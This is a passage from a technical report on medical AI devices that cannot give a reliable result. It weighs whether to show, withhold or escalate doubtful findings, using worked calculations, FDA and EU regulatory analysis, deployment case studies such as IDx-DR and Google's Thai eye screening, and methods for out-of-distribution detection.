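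None of the six behaviours is inherently safe design, since each begins after the model has received a case it cannot handle. Inherently safe design requires changing the tool itself. If films of patients lying down cause much of the doubt, the manufacturer could limit the intended use to patients who can stand. It could also remove "no pneumothorax" from the possible results, so that the tool reports only suspected collapses. Doctors would then never see a false all-clear, although some would still treat the absence of a report as one. A team that chooses a gate without making such changes should be able to explain why it rejected them.

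| Behaviour | Place in the order | New risks to check |
|---|---|---|
| Show the result with a warning | Information for safety | Doctors stop noticing the warning, or dismiss correct results because of it |
| Withhold and alert | Protective measure that depends on a person responding | Delay, extra work, an alert that nobody sees |
| Withhold silently | Protective measure | Nobody knows that the film needs a reader |
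| Request a new image or test | Protective measure | Delay, extra radiation, repeats that settle nothing |
| Switch to a simpler method | Protective measure | The simpler method fails on the same films, and its result looks just as trustworthy |
| Take the device out of use | Protective measure | Staff who rely on the tool have to manage every film without it |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A line of text beside a result is information for safety, but hiding a doubtful result until the doctor has recorded their own reading of the film enforces a step, which is closer to a protective measure. Withholding a result and sending an alert has features of both. The software blocks the result without anyone having to act, but the patient then depends on a person responding to the alert, which is the weakness of information for safety. A manufacturer should not claim the full risk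 reduction of a protective measure for a design that works only when the night shift is fully staffed.

A measure higher in the order does not guarantee a lower risk either. After choosing a measure, the manufacturer must verify that it works and check whether it creates new risks or changes any already estimated. Withholding a result adds the risk that someone misreads the empty field. It also changes the risk for patients whose collapsed lung the tool would have reported correctly, because they now depend on someone else to find it.

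### When withholding reduces missed cases

A short calculation shows how much depends on that person. Suppose the X-ray tool is somewhat less accurate than estimated earlier and, without a gate, misses 20 of the year's 200 collapsed lungs. Suppose also that the doctor believes every result on the screen.

The manufacturer adds a gate that withholds 1,000 of the 10,000 films. Those 1,000 films include 50 collapsed lungs, of which the model would have missed 12. The other 9,000 films include 150 collapsed lungs, and the released results miss 8 of them. If m is the share of the 50 withheld cases that the clinician misses, then

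total misses = 8 + 50m

The gate reduces misses only if 8 + 50m is less than 20, which means that m must be below 12/50, or 24%.

| Share of withheld cases that the clinician misses (m) | Total misses a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 |
| 8% | 12 |
| 24% | 20, the same as without a gate |
| 50% | 33 |
| 100% | 58 |

The break-even figure of 24% is also the model's miss rate on the withheld collapsed lungs. The gate therefore helps only if the hospital misses fewer of them than the model would have. Blur and skin folds make the withheld films harder for people to read too, so a doctor who rarely misses a collapsed lung on ordinary films may miss far more on these.

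Reading skill only partly determines m. Suppose nobody acts on 10% of the alerts, and the reader misses 15% of the collapsed lungs on the films that are read. Then m is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5%. Together, these failures cancel almost all of the gate's benefit.

The assumption that the doctor believes every result also overstates the gate's benefit. If doctors caught half of the tool's misses by looking at the film themselves, the department would have 10 misses without the gate and 4 + 50m with it, and the break-even point would fall to 12%. A manufacturer would also have to estimate the break-even point from test films, and 50 cases is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 12 misses in 50 cases runs from about 14% to 37%, so a team that expects m to be 20% cannot be sure that its gate prevents any misses.

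The calculation leaves out false alarms and delay. Of the 1,000 withheld films, 950 show no collapsed lung. The tool would have raised a false alarm on some of these, so withholding its results may spare a few patients an unnecessary chest drain. But the tool would also have correctly reported 38 of the 50 collapsed lungs within minutes, and those patients now wait for a reader. A gate that leaves the number of misses unchanged could still make patients better or worse off, depending on how many unnecessary drains it prevents and how long the wait is.

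### The case for showing a doubtful result anyway

Those 38 correct results are the best argument against withholding. The model is less reliable on doubtful films, but it still detects about three quarters of the collapsed lungs on them, and a gate discards that information. Doctors routinely work with uncertain evidence and might reasonably object to software that withholds useful findings.

Ignored warnings also do less harm than ignored alerts about withheld films. The department has 20 misses if doctors ignore every warning, the same as without a gate, and 58 if nobody acts on the alerts.

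This argument assumes that doctors will give a doubtful result the right weight, which they may not. A doctor may believe a wrong "no pneumothorax" despite the warning, or dismiss a correct "pneumothorax" because of it. Suppose doctors believe half of the 12 wrong results and dismiss 5% of the 38 correct ones. That adds about 8 misses to the 8 among the released results, for a total of 16. Withholding would lead to fewer misses only if m were below about 16%.

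Showing doubtful results is easiest to justify when clinicians perform poorly without them. Unfortunately, those clinicians are also likely to be the least able to spot the model's mistakes. Experiments with clinicians can help a team estimate how often clinicians err on their own and how often they miss the model's errors. The team should still check these rates with its own users, because a doctor who sees three low-confidence warnings a day may soon stop reading them.

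A manufacturer could also treat the two results differently. The gate could show a doubtful "pneumothorax" as a possible finding that needs checking, but withhold a doubtful "no pneumothorax" and send an alert. An unnecessary check is usually less dangerous than a false all-clear. If m is 8% and doctors still dismiss 5% of the correct findings, total misses fall to about 11. If m is 30%, they are between 13 and 14, compared with 23 if the gate withholds everything doubtful.

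This design has two drawbacks. Doctors see more false alarms, and they may work out that the tool withholds a result only when it leans towards "no pneumothorax" and take the notice itself as mild reassurance. The manufacturer would also have to test whether this happens.

### Four clinical settings

The right behaviour also depends on who else looks at the case. If the X-ray tool were a second reader, with a radiologist reading every film before seeing the tool's result, withholding a result would cause no extra delay. A short notice that the tool could not assess the film would be enough. Showing the doubtful result with a warning would also be defensible, since the radiologist would already have formed an opinion. The danger is that radiologists may gradually start to read faster because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes. Films without a result would then get a quicker reading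 and no second check.

In worklist triage, the software decides which films the radiologist reads first. Withholding a result silently leaves a doubtful film in its ordinary place in the queue, which ignores a large difference in risk. In the example, about 5% of doubtful films show a collapsed lung, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 of the films on which the tool releases "no pneumothorax". Moving doubtful films up the queue, behind those the tool flags as positive, would bring forward about three films a day. Other patients would wait slightly longer, and the manufacturer should check how much longer on a busy night.

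When autonomous screening software reads eye photographs and no human checks them, a silently withheld result may go unnoticed until the patient's next yearly appointment. Withholding the result and sending an alert works well for eye disease that progresses slowly, provided that the programme has people to review the withheld cases. Some approved eye-screening devices already work this way. A programme that takes 10,000 photographs a year and withholds 10% of the results needs someone to grade about 19 photographs a week. It also needs a record showing that every photograph ended in a result, a booked repeat or a completed human reading.

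A patient-facing tool may have no clinician to alert. If an app that assesses chest symptoms at home reports that it could not reach a result, one user may be frightened and another reassured, thinking that anything serious would have shown up. Showing the doubtful result with a warning is hard to defend, because most patients cannot check it. The most defensible option is to fall back on fixed advice that does not depend on the model, such as telling anyone with sudden chest pain and breathlessness to seek emergency care.

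Sending every doubtful case to hospital is not a safe default either. If 50 of every 1,000 such users need urgent care, the app would cause 19 unnecessary visits for each necessary one. Users who have made one unnecessary trip may ignore the advice the next time. Current tools may also choose these cases poorly. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that medical AI is much worse at identifying when it needs help than at passing medical exams or solving diagnostic puzzles.

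### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI, the technology that ISO's new supplement leaves out. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The comment period ended on October 19. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. Formal policy could still be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

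If the X-ray tool's model is an ordinary classifier, the paper does not cover it. The paper's discussion of escalation (directing a patient to more urgent care) is still useful for designing a gate. Under-escalation leaves a sick patient without help, and over-escalation sends people to urgent care unnecessarily. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA sees possible safety concerns with both.

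The proposed tests reflect this. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, lists ten elements that the agency might use to benchmark a device. Three of them bear directly on withholding:

- Under safety-critical recognition and escalation, testers would measure how long a device takes to escalate as a patient's condition develops, and whether it gives too much reassurance.
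- Under scope maintenance, they would check that the device stays within its intended use, and would count refusing too often as a failure.
- Under calibration and clinical deferral, they would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

A device that withheld every result would never show false confidence, but it would fail by withholding reliable results too (over-refusal). A manufacturer would therefore have to measure both what its gate blocks unnecessarily and what it lets through.

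The paper's general risk framework works less well for withheld results. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the framework's two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving a risk score, through strongly recommending emergency care, to acting without supervision. The second is the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971, reasoning that harm from a wrong output becomes more likely as oversight decreases.

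That comparison works for wrong results but not for missing ones. An empty field contains no recommendation or incorrect output, so it would rate as harmless on both axes, even if a doctor read it as "normal". A manufacturer that used only this framework could overlook that misreading, which is the main risk of its gate. An ISO 14971 analysis can include the risk because it starts from hazardous situations.

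The FDA is also considering who uses the device. Arnold & Porter note that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, and that the agency has raised questions about tools for generalists as opposed to specialists. Both points weaken the case for relying on a warning. Innolitics says the FDA has concluded that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, while Crowell & Moring say the agency is still considering the question. Crowell & Moring's reading fits a discussion paper better, but a manufacturer would be unwise to depend on a disclaimer in either case.

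### What EU law requires

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, already applies in the EU. Its Annex I ranks risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971 and includes alarms among the protective measures. For software, the annex also requires manufacturers to adopt appropriate means to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, any risks or loss of performance resulting from a single fault.

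A crashed server or a corrupted model file is a fault of this kind. A score of 0.55 on a blurred film probably isn't, because nothing has broken. The manufacturer still has to control that risk, but under the annex's general duty to reduce risks rather than its provision on faults. So it makes sense for a risk file to treat a broken tool and an uncertain model as separate causes, even if both lead to the same notice on the screen.

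The EU's AI Act will add requirements written specifically for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a deadline of August 2, 2028, a year later than lawmakers originally planned, for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the date. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, this category includes most medical devices that use AI.

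A tool already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so manufacturers that sell to public hospitals should find out whether those customers count as public authorities.

The relationship between the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules may change before 2028. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices in the EU, notes that the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly, but left medical devices on it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework. The Council of the European Union reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position on that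 proposal in early 2027.

Under the AI Act's rules on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to halt it in a "safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. This describes a person taking the whole device out of use. The article does not define what makes the resulting state safe, so the manufacturer has to determine that in its risk analysis.

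Article 14 does not settle whether a device should show or withhold a doubtful result. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard or override it, which supports showing them the result. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, which supports withholding it. The article is clearer about who carries out oversight. The manufacturer can build measures into the system, identify measures for the user's organisation to carry out, or do both. It can therefore build in a gate that withholds doubtful results and, as part of the design, specify a rota of people at the organisation to read the withheld films.

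In the Act's preamble, *Recital 75* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) comes closest to describing a gate. It gives fail-safe plans as an example of a technical solution and describes them as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside predetermined boundaries. The binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is looser. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lets manufacturers achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A manufacturer does not have to include a gate if it can make the tool resilient in another way.

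Article 15 also requires manufacturers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a gate can make that figure misleading. Without its gate, the X-ray tool finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 90%. With the gate, it withholds its results for 50 of the 200 and finds 142 of the remaining 150, or nearly 95%, although the model has not improved. A hospital that sees only the higher figure cannot tell that its staff must find those 50 collapsed lungs a year without the tool. The instructions should therefore also state how many results the gate withholds and how many of those are for X-rays that show the disease.

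## What existing diagnostic systems do when they cannot give a result

Many medical models have no way to withhold a result. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, noted that four of the most widely cited models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining when uncertain. A radiologist made a similar complaint in late 2025, when Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*: "the software will never say that it doesn't know". The physicians thought AI could be most valuable in borderline cases, but they also trusted it least in those cases.

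Some products withhold results. The best evidence on what happens next comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, diabetes-related damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness.

### IDx-DR and its "insufficient quality" result

In 2018 IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore) became the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care office take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If a photograph fails, the operator gets feedback within seconds and can retake it. If retakes don't help, the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. The visit ends with one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality.

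If a patient gets no result, the clinic should always retest them immediately or refer them to an eye care provider, according to the IDx-DR warnings reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018). Patients who still have no result after pupil-dilating drops should see an eye care provider, because they may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis from expert graders, 33 (4%) had a final result of "insufficient quality". That figure would have been much higher without repeat photographs, which about 35% of patients needed at least once, and pupil-dilating drops, which 24% needed before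 the software could give a result.

A smaller study of the software's consistency also supports retesting. Staff took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 people, and the software rejected five of the 240 sets. All five came from one person, whose other five sets passed.

The trial's accuracy figures exclude the 33 patients without a result, although ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. The table recalculates sensitivity and specificity under different assumptions about what happens to these patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the screening identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the screening clears. The table uses the trial's raw counts, so its first row differs slightly from the trial's adjusted headline figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

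| What happens to the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The trial leaves them out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| The clinic refers them all | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| The clinic treats them all as healthy | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

Referring everyone without a result catches the ten patients with the disease and sends 23 others to an eye clinic unnecessarily. That is a modest burden for a disease that usually progresses slowly. Treating them all as healthy would bring sensitivity below the trial's 85% target, even with the same software. The trial's accuracy figures therefore apply to the screening service only if clinics act on missing results.

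Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case analysis in which sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but it concerns 40 other patients, who had no complete reference diagnosis. It does not show what would happen if clinics neglected the 33 patients whose results were withheld. The FDA's summary counts 38 such patients in some places and 33 in others. Ten had disease under either count, so the share with disease is 26% or 30%, close to the 24% among patients who got a result. But the group is so small that, using the trial's count of 33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 47%.

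The quality check cannot catch the diagnostic algorithm's errors on clear photographs. Among patients whose photographs passed, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software gave 25 of them the result "not detected". The Belgian radiologist's complaint applies to IDx-DR too, because the software always gives an answer once the photographs are good enough.

Two later eye-screening products also have a third possible result: "ungradable" for EyeArt (Innolitics, 2020) and "insufficient quality" for AEYE-DS (Innolitics, 2022).

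### The same software in a German hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 875 inpatients at a specialist diabetes hospital between February 2020 and November 2021. The software could not analyse the photographs of 228 patients (26.1%), and staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from another 92 (10.5%). More than a third of the patients had no result, about nine times the share in the US trial, where staff used the system differently.

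The procedure probably explains much of the difference. Staff did not use drops to widen the pupils, because this can be risky for some patients and the researchers wanted a method that worked without an ophthalmologist present. Staff also could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. If the US trial had ruled out drops, roughly a quarter of its patients would have had no result either. Staff also photographed 47 of the German patients with a second type of camera, which the FDA's authorisation does not cover, and failed to get a full set of photographs from 40% of them.

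The operator also mattered. One nurse failed to get a full set from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. A medical student's rate of unanalysable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days. A clinic that sees its rate of withheld results rise should therefore check for new or out-of-practice staff before attributing the rise to the model.

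The patients without a result differed systematically from those who got one. Their average age was 61 if their photographs were unanalysable and 64 if they lacked a full set, compared with 46 for patients with a result. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. The software could not analyse the photographs of about 60% of the patients with a documented cataract that obscured the retina, and staff did not get a full set from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. These patients particularly need an examination, so a service that does not keep track of missing results will lose some of its sickest patients to follow-up.

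A specialist reading the same photographs could have supplied few of these missing results. Of all the cases with photographs, the software rejected 29%, and ophthalmologists could read the rejected photographs in only 5.1%. Most of the patients with rejected photographs needed an examination or new photographs. The quality check also made the opposite error in 2.8% of the cases, where the software gave a result from photographs that the ophthalmologists considered unreadable.

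No patient in the study had to rely on the software, because the protocol included a full examination by an ophthalmologist, with dilated pupils, two days after the photographs. The missing results therefore had little effect on the hospital.

### Google's eye-screening study in Thailand

Patients in an earlier study in Thailand had no such examination available. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using Google's model to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that clinics with limited resources had difficulty achieving the image quality the model required.

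According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses used to send photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's model could in principle give one in less than ten minutes. But its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

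Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the image showed no disease and the appointment was unnecessary. They sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit a rejected photograph. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the software had to upload each image for analysis. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

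If the software had rejected one patient in five nationally, this fallback would have required roughly 540,000 specialist appointments a year. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and aimed to screen 60% of them each year. It had 200 retinal specialists, so each would have had 2,700 of these appointments a year, or about 11 every working day, in addition to seeing the patients in whom screening had found disease.

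During the study, the researchers changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, and the clinic no longer referred those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It also brought back something close to the old arrangement, in which a specialist elsewhere looked at the photographs.

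The German results suggest that specialist review can't always help. A specialist with the medical records may be able to decide that a patient can safely wait, but cannot see a retina hidden behind a cataract. Review works best when the software rejects images that a specialist could grade, as the Thai nurses suspected it did. Before choosing the fallback, a manufacturer can test for this by asking specialists to grade a sample of rejected images.

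Rejection rates can also vary widely within one programme. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes a prospective study at several Thai sites in which a deep learning system performed as well as retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images. Assuming one image per patient, a clinic with 50 patients a day would have about four to follow up at the lowest rate and about 20 at the highest, which could overwhelm a fallback designed for four.

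### What happens after an unreadable photograph

A referral protects a patient only if the examination takes place. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (2024) points out that there is little evidence on whether it does. Two other American programmes that send photographs away for grading show how differently clinics can handle the same result.

*In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* (2023) describes a programme that classed patients as indeterminate if one eye looked healthy and graders could not assess the other. If the readable eye had even mild retinopathy, they classed the patient as positive. The programme advised indeterminate patients to seek follow-up as if it had found severe disease, and a call centre tried up to three times to book an appointment.

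*Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* (2023) examined a programme where practice was less consistent. Guidelines suggested referring patients with unreadable photographs, but some primary care providers chose to repeat the screening. Some providers contacted their patients directly, while other patients learned that their photographs were ungradable only through an online portal. A patient could easily take "ungradable" to mean that nothing was wrong, or that someone would call if it mattered.

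For a manufacturer, "refer the patient" is an incomplete description of a fallback. The Bronx programme specified how urgent the appointment was, who would arrange it and how many times they would try. In West Virginia, individual providers had to decide much of this themselves, and the same ungradable photograph could lead to a referral, another photograph or an unexplained message.

### Inconclusive heart-rhythm readings on a smartwatch

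With a smartwatch, the patient may be the only person who sees that a result is missing. Apple's ECG app uses the watch to record the heart's electrical activity and check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In 2018, the FDA classified the app as electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use.

The app labels a recording "inconclusive" when it cannot classify the rhythm. The causes can include movement, poor skin contact, a heart rate outside the range the app can assess, and a rhythm it was not designed to recognise. The app uses the same label for harmless causes, which are easily fixed by sitting still and trying again, and for those that could be signs of a heart problem.

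Repeated use makes inconclusive readings hard to avoid. If 10% of recordings are inconclusive, someone who makes a recording every day would expect three inconclusive readings a month. If the readings were independent, the chance of getting at least one in a month would be about 96%. Someone who has seen several harmless inconclusive readings may dismiss the next one, even if it comes with chest pain.

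A repeat recording is a reasonable fallback for a person who feels well, but the fixed advice to seek emergency care for symptoms such as chest pain should apply whatever the watch displays.

### Radiology tools that fall back on the ordinary queue

If triage software cannot process a scan, for instance because the file is incomplete or shows the wrong part of the body, the fallback is the radiologist's ordinary queue, where the scan keeps its place.

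This can leave the patient waiting longer than they would have without the software. Suppose the X-ray tool only set priorities and performed like BriefCase, the triage product that wrongly flagged 9.2% of films without a collapsed lung. It would move about three films a day to the front of the queue, most of them false alarms. An unprocessed film showing a collapsed lung would wait behind them. The extra delay might be only a few minutes, but it would grow if the radiologist were busy or the software raised more false alarms.

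Because an unprocessed scan looks the same as one the software cleared, a complete failure can go unnoticed. If the software failed on a Friday night, the radiologist might see only that fewer scans than usual had been flagged. A separate "not analysed" status would let radiologists tell the two apart.

In autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, the software issues the final report for films it confidently classifies as normal, and a radiologist reads all the others. Doubtful films go to the radiologist in the same way as abnormal ones, and the radiologist does not need to know which are which.

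Making the software more cautious does little harm under this arrangement. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 routine chest X-rays a year, and the software reports 2,000 as normal and passes the other 8,000 to radiologists. If the manufacturer made the software more cautious and it reported only 1,000, the radiologists would read 9,000, which is still fewer than the 10,000 they read before the hospital bought the software. The hospital loses this safety margin if it cuts radiologists' hours on the assumption that the software will always report 2,000 films.

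The greater danger comes from the films the software does report. If one in 500 of the 2,000 "normal" films shows something important, four patients a year will receive a false all-clear, and no radiologist is due to read their films. With triage software, a radiologist could still find the problem. So a manufacturer of autonomous software has good reason to withhold results readily, provided radiologists are still available to read the films.

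### KinyaMed's instruction to triage by hand

The developer of the Kinyarwanda triage system described earlier, which nobody has yet used with patients, replaced its keyword matcher with an error that tells staff to triage by hand. According to *KinyaMed*, the system then stores nothing about the case, not even the patient's symptom report. This keeps a guess out of the patient's record, but if nobody sees the error, the system has no entry to remind staff that the patient is waiting. A safer version might store the patient's message and mark it as needing manual triage, without assigning an urgency.

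The design's queue also places cases that the model declined, or answered with low confidence, behind critical cases but ahead of urgent and routine ones, so that a lack of information is not treated as evidence that a patient can wait. But the paper also states that the system writes no queue entry when the model cannot classify a case. It does not reconcile the two rules, and staff would need to know which one applies before relying on either.

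Patients receive a receipt, their place in the queue and instructions on when to seek more urgent help. The wording has the same structure at every level of urgency and never suggests that the patient can safely stay at home. This avoids the problem in West Virginia, where patients could see an ungradable result with no advice.

The system's checks came partly from a failure that would not have triggered this error. A developer can load the model without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can process. The model then cannot read the message but still produces plausible probabilities without raising an error. A rule that withholds results when the model fails is useful only if the software detects such failures, so the project's testing tool now checks for this one by measuring the tokenizer's vocabulary and how many words it fails to recognise.

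### Who takes on the withheld cases

The table compares the systems by what triggers withholding and who is responsible for the patient afterwards.

| System | What triggers withholding | What the user sees | Who takes on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR in the US | Poor photographs despite repeats and drops | "Insufficient quality" | The clinic retests or an eye care provider examines the patient |
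| IDx-DR in the German study | Poor photographs, with no drops or retakes after rejection | "Insufficient test quality" | An ophthalmologist who was already due to examine the patient |
| Google's model in Thailand | Photographs below the quality standard | No result | At first a specialist at another clinic, later a specialist reviewing the image |
| Smartwatch ECG | A recording that the app cannot classify | "Inconclusive" | The user |
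| Radiology triage | A scan that the software cannot process | No flag, or a "not analysed" status | The radiologist, in the usual order |
| Autonomous normal reporting | Any film not confidently normal | No automatic report | The radiologist |
| KinyaMed, in development | Missing model, failed classification or timeout | An error with an instruction to triage by hand | Staff, if they see the error |

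Withholding a result protects patients when someone is ready to take the case. The German hospital could manage without results for more than a third of its patients because their examinations were already planned. In Thailand, the software rejected a smaller share of cases, but the rejections led to lost working days and difficult journeys. The comparison is imperfect because the studies involved different patients and software, and neither measured whether withholding a result saved anyone's sight. But the Thai researchers reduced the burden by changing who reviewed the images, which is good evidence that the fallback procedure was part of the problem.

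The invented X-ray tool differs from the radiology products because the emergency doctor using it acts hours before the radiologist reads the film. When the tool withholds a result, the hospital therefore has to find someone else who can read the film at short notice, including at night.

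## Detecting that a result should not be trusted

A gate can withhold a doubtful result only if it has some sign that the result is doubtful. The X-ray tool can run four checks, listed here in the order a film passes through them.

| Check | What it computes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the file is a chest X-ray of adequate quality | A knee X-ray, a blurred film | A sharp film that misleads the model |
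| Resemblance to the training data | How far the film lies from the training films | Films from an unfamiliar machine | A familiar-looking film with a skin fold |
| Confidence | How far the score is from 0.5, and how steady it is | Borderline films | Wrong results with extreme scores |
| Agreement | Whether separately built models give the same result | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that the models share |

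### Checking the input

The easiest check takes place before the model runs. In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) propose that software confirm the type of scan and read the file's DICOM tags, labels that record details such as the body part. They also propose that it compare settings such as resolution with permitted ranges, and measure noise, movement and foreign objects against the manufacturer's limits.

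Tags can be wrong. If a radiographer selects "chest" for an abdominal film, the file passes a check that reads only the tag. The tool therefore also needs to identify the body part from the image itself.

Quality limits should be based on the model's errors rather than on what looks acceptable to a person. A team can blur a set of test films in small steps and note where the error rate starts to rise. Setting the limit there rejects blurred films that the model often gets wrong without also rejecting those it reads correctly. The limit doesn't catch sharp films that are hard to interpret, and IDx-DR's quality check had the same gap.

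Cardoso and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that supply imaging technology, suggest that hospitals run such checks on a shared platform for all their AI tools. This would spare each manufacturer from building its own. But the platform may not have access to a model's internal workings, which the best versions of the next check require.

### Comparing the image with the training data

A valid, sharp image can still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. One common way to detect this uses the network's features, which are the numbers its inner layers compute from each image. For each diagnosis, the developer records the average and spread of these features across the training films. The software then measures how far a new film's features lie from the nearest average, in units of that spread. If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of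 2, a film with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to hundreds of features and accounts for correlations between them.

A simpler method treats a low top score as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Its main measure was the AUROC, here the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. On foreign images that broadly resembled the training data, the top-score method averaged 53% and the Mahalanobis distance 79%.

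A version of the Mahalanobis distance that uses several layers of the network reached 96%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The method did very well when the scanner and laboratory changed along with the type of tumour, but much worse when only the tumour changed. Such a detector might flag images from a hospital's new X-ray machine but miss a disease absent from the training films. The method's developers also tuned it with examples of foreign images, which a manufacturer may not have.

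Detectors can also miss objects that look unlike what the model examines. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods and found that most were worse at detecting such objects. On photographs of reddish skin lesions, for example, the Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting red ink than black ink. These objects also reduced the lesion classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink.

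The same team trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and then added small squares to the images. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, the pattern reversed, which is good evidence that the model's task affects what the detector can find. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) also found that detection in fetal ultrasound depends on the classifier's task. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a detector that worked for one product will work for another.

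Changes in scanner settings are a particular concern because they are common and users may not notice them. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such changes made models worse at predicting cancer survival from CT scans, and that widely used detectors could miss the affected scans. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports similar failures in models that combine images and text.

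A model can read an unfamiliar film correctly. If a hospital buys a new machine whose films the model reads well, a detector sensitive to unfamiliar films may withhold hundreds of correct results.

### Why a score is not a probability of being right

The last layer of a network produces a raw number known as a logit. For a tool with two possible results, a formula turns the logit, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

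score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula produces a score that looks like a probability for any image, even an unrelated one such as a photograph of a foot. Training raises the score of the correct result on each training film, and it can continue to do so after the network classifies the film correctly, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Training does not check the scores against how often the network is right on new films.

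A score that was accurate during development can overstate the probability of disease where the disease is rarer. Suppose half the films in the development data showed a collapsed lung, and so did nine in ten of the films with a score of 0.9, giving odds of 9 to 1. In the emergency department, only 2% of films show a collapsed lung, so the odds before looking at the film are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. If films with a collapsed lung and films without one each look the same as they did in the development data, a score of 0.9 now means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%.

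### Calibration and temperature scaling

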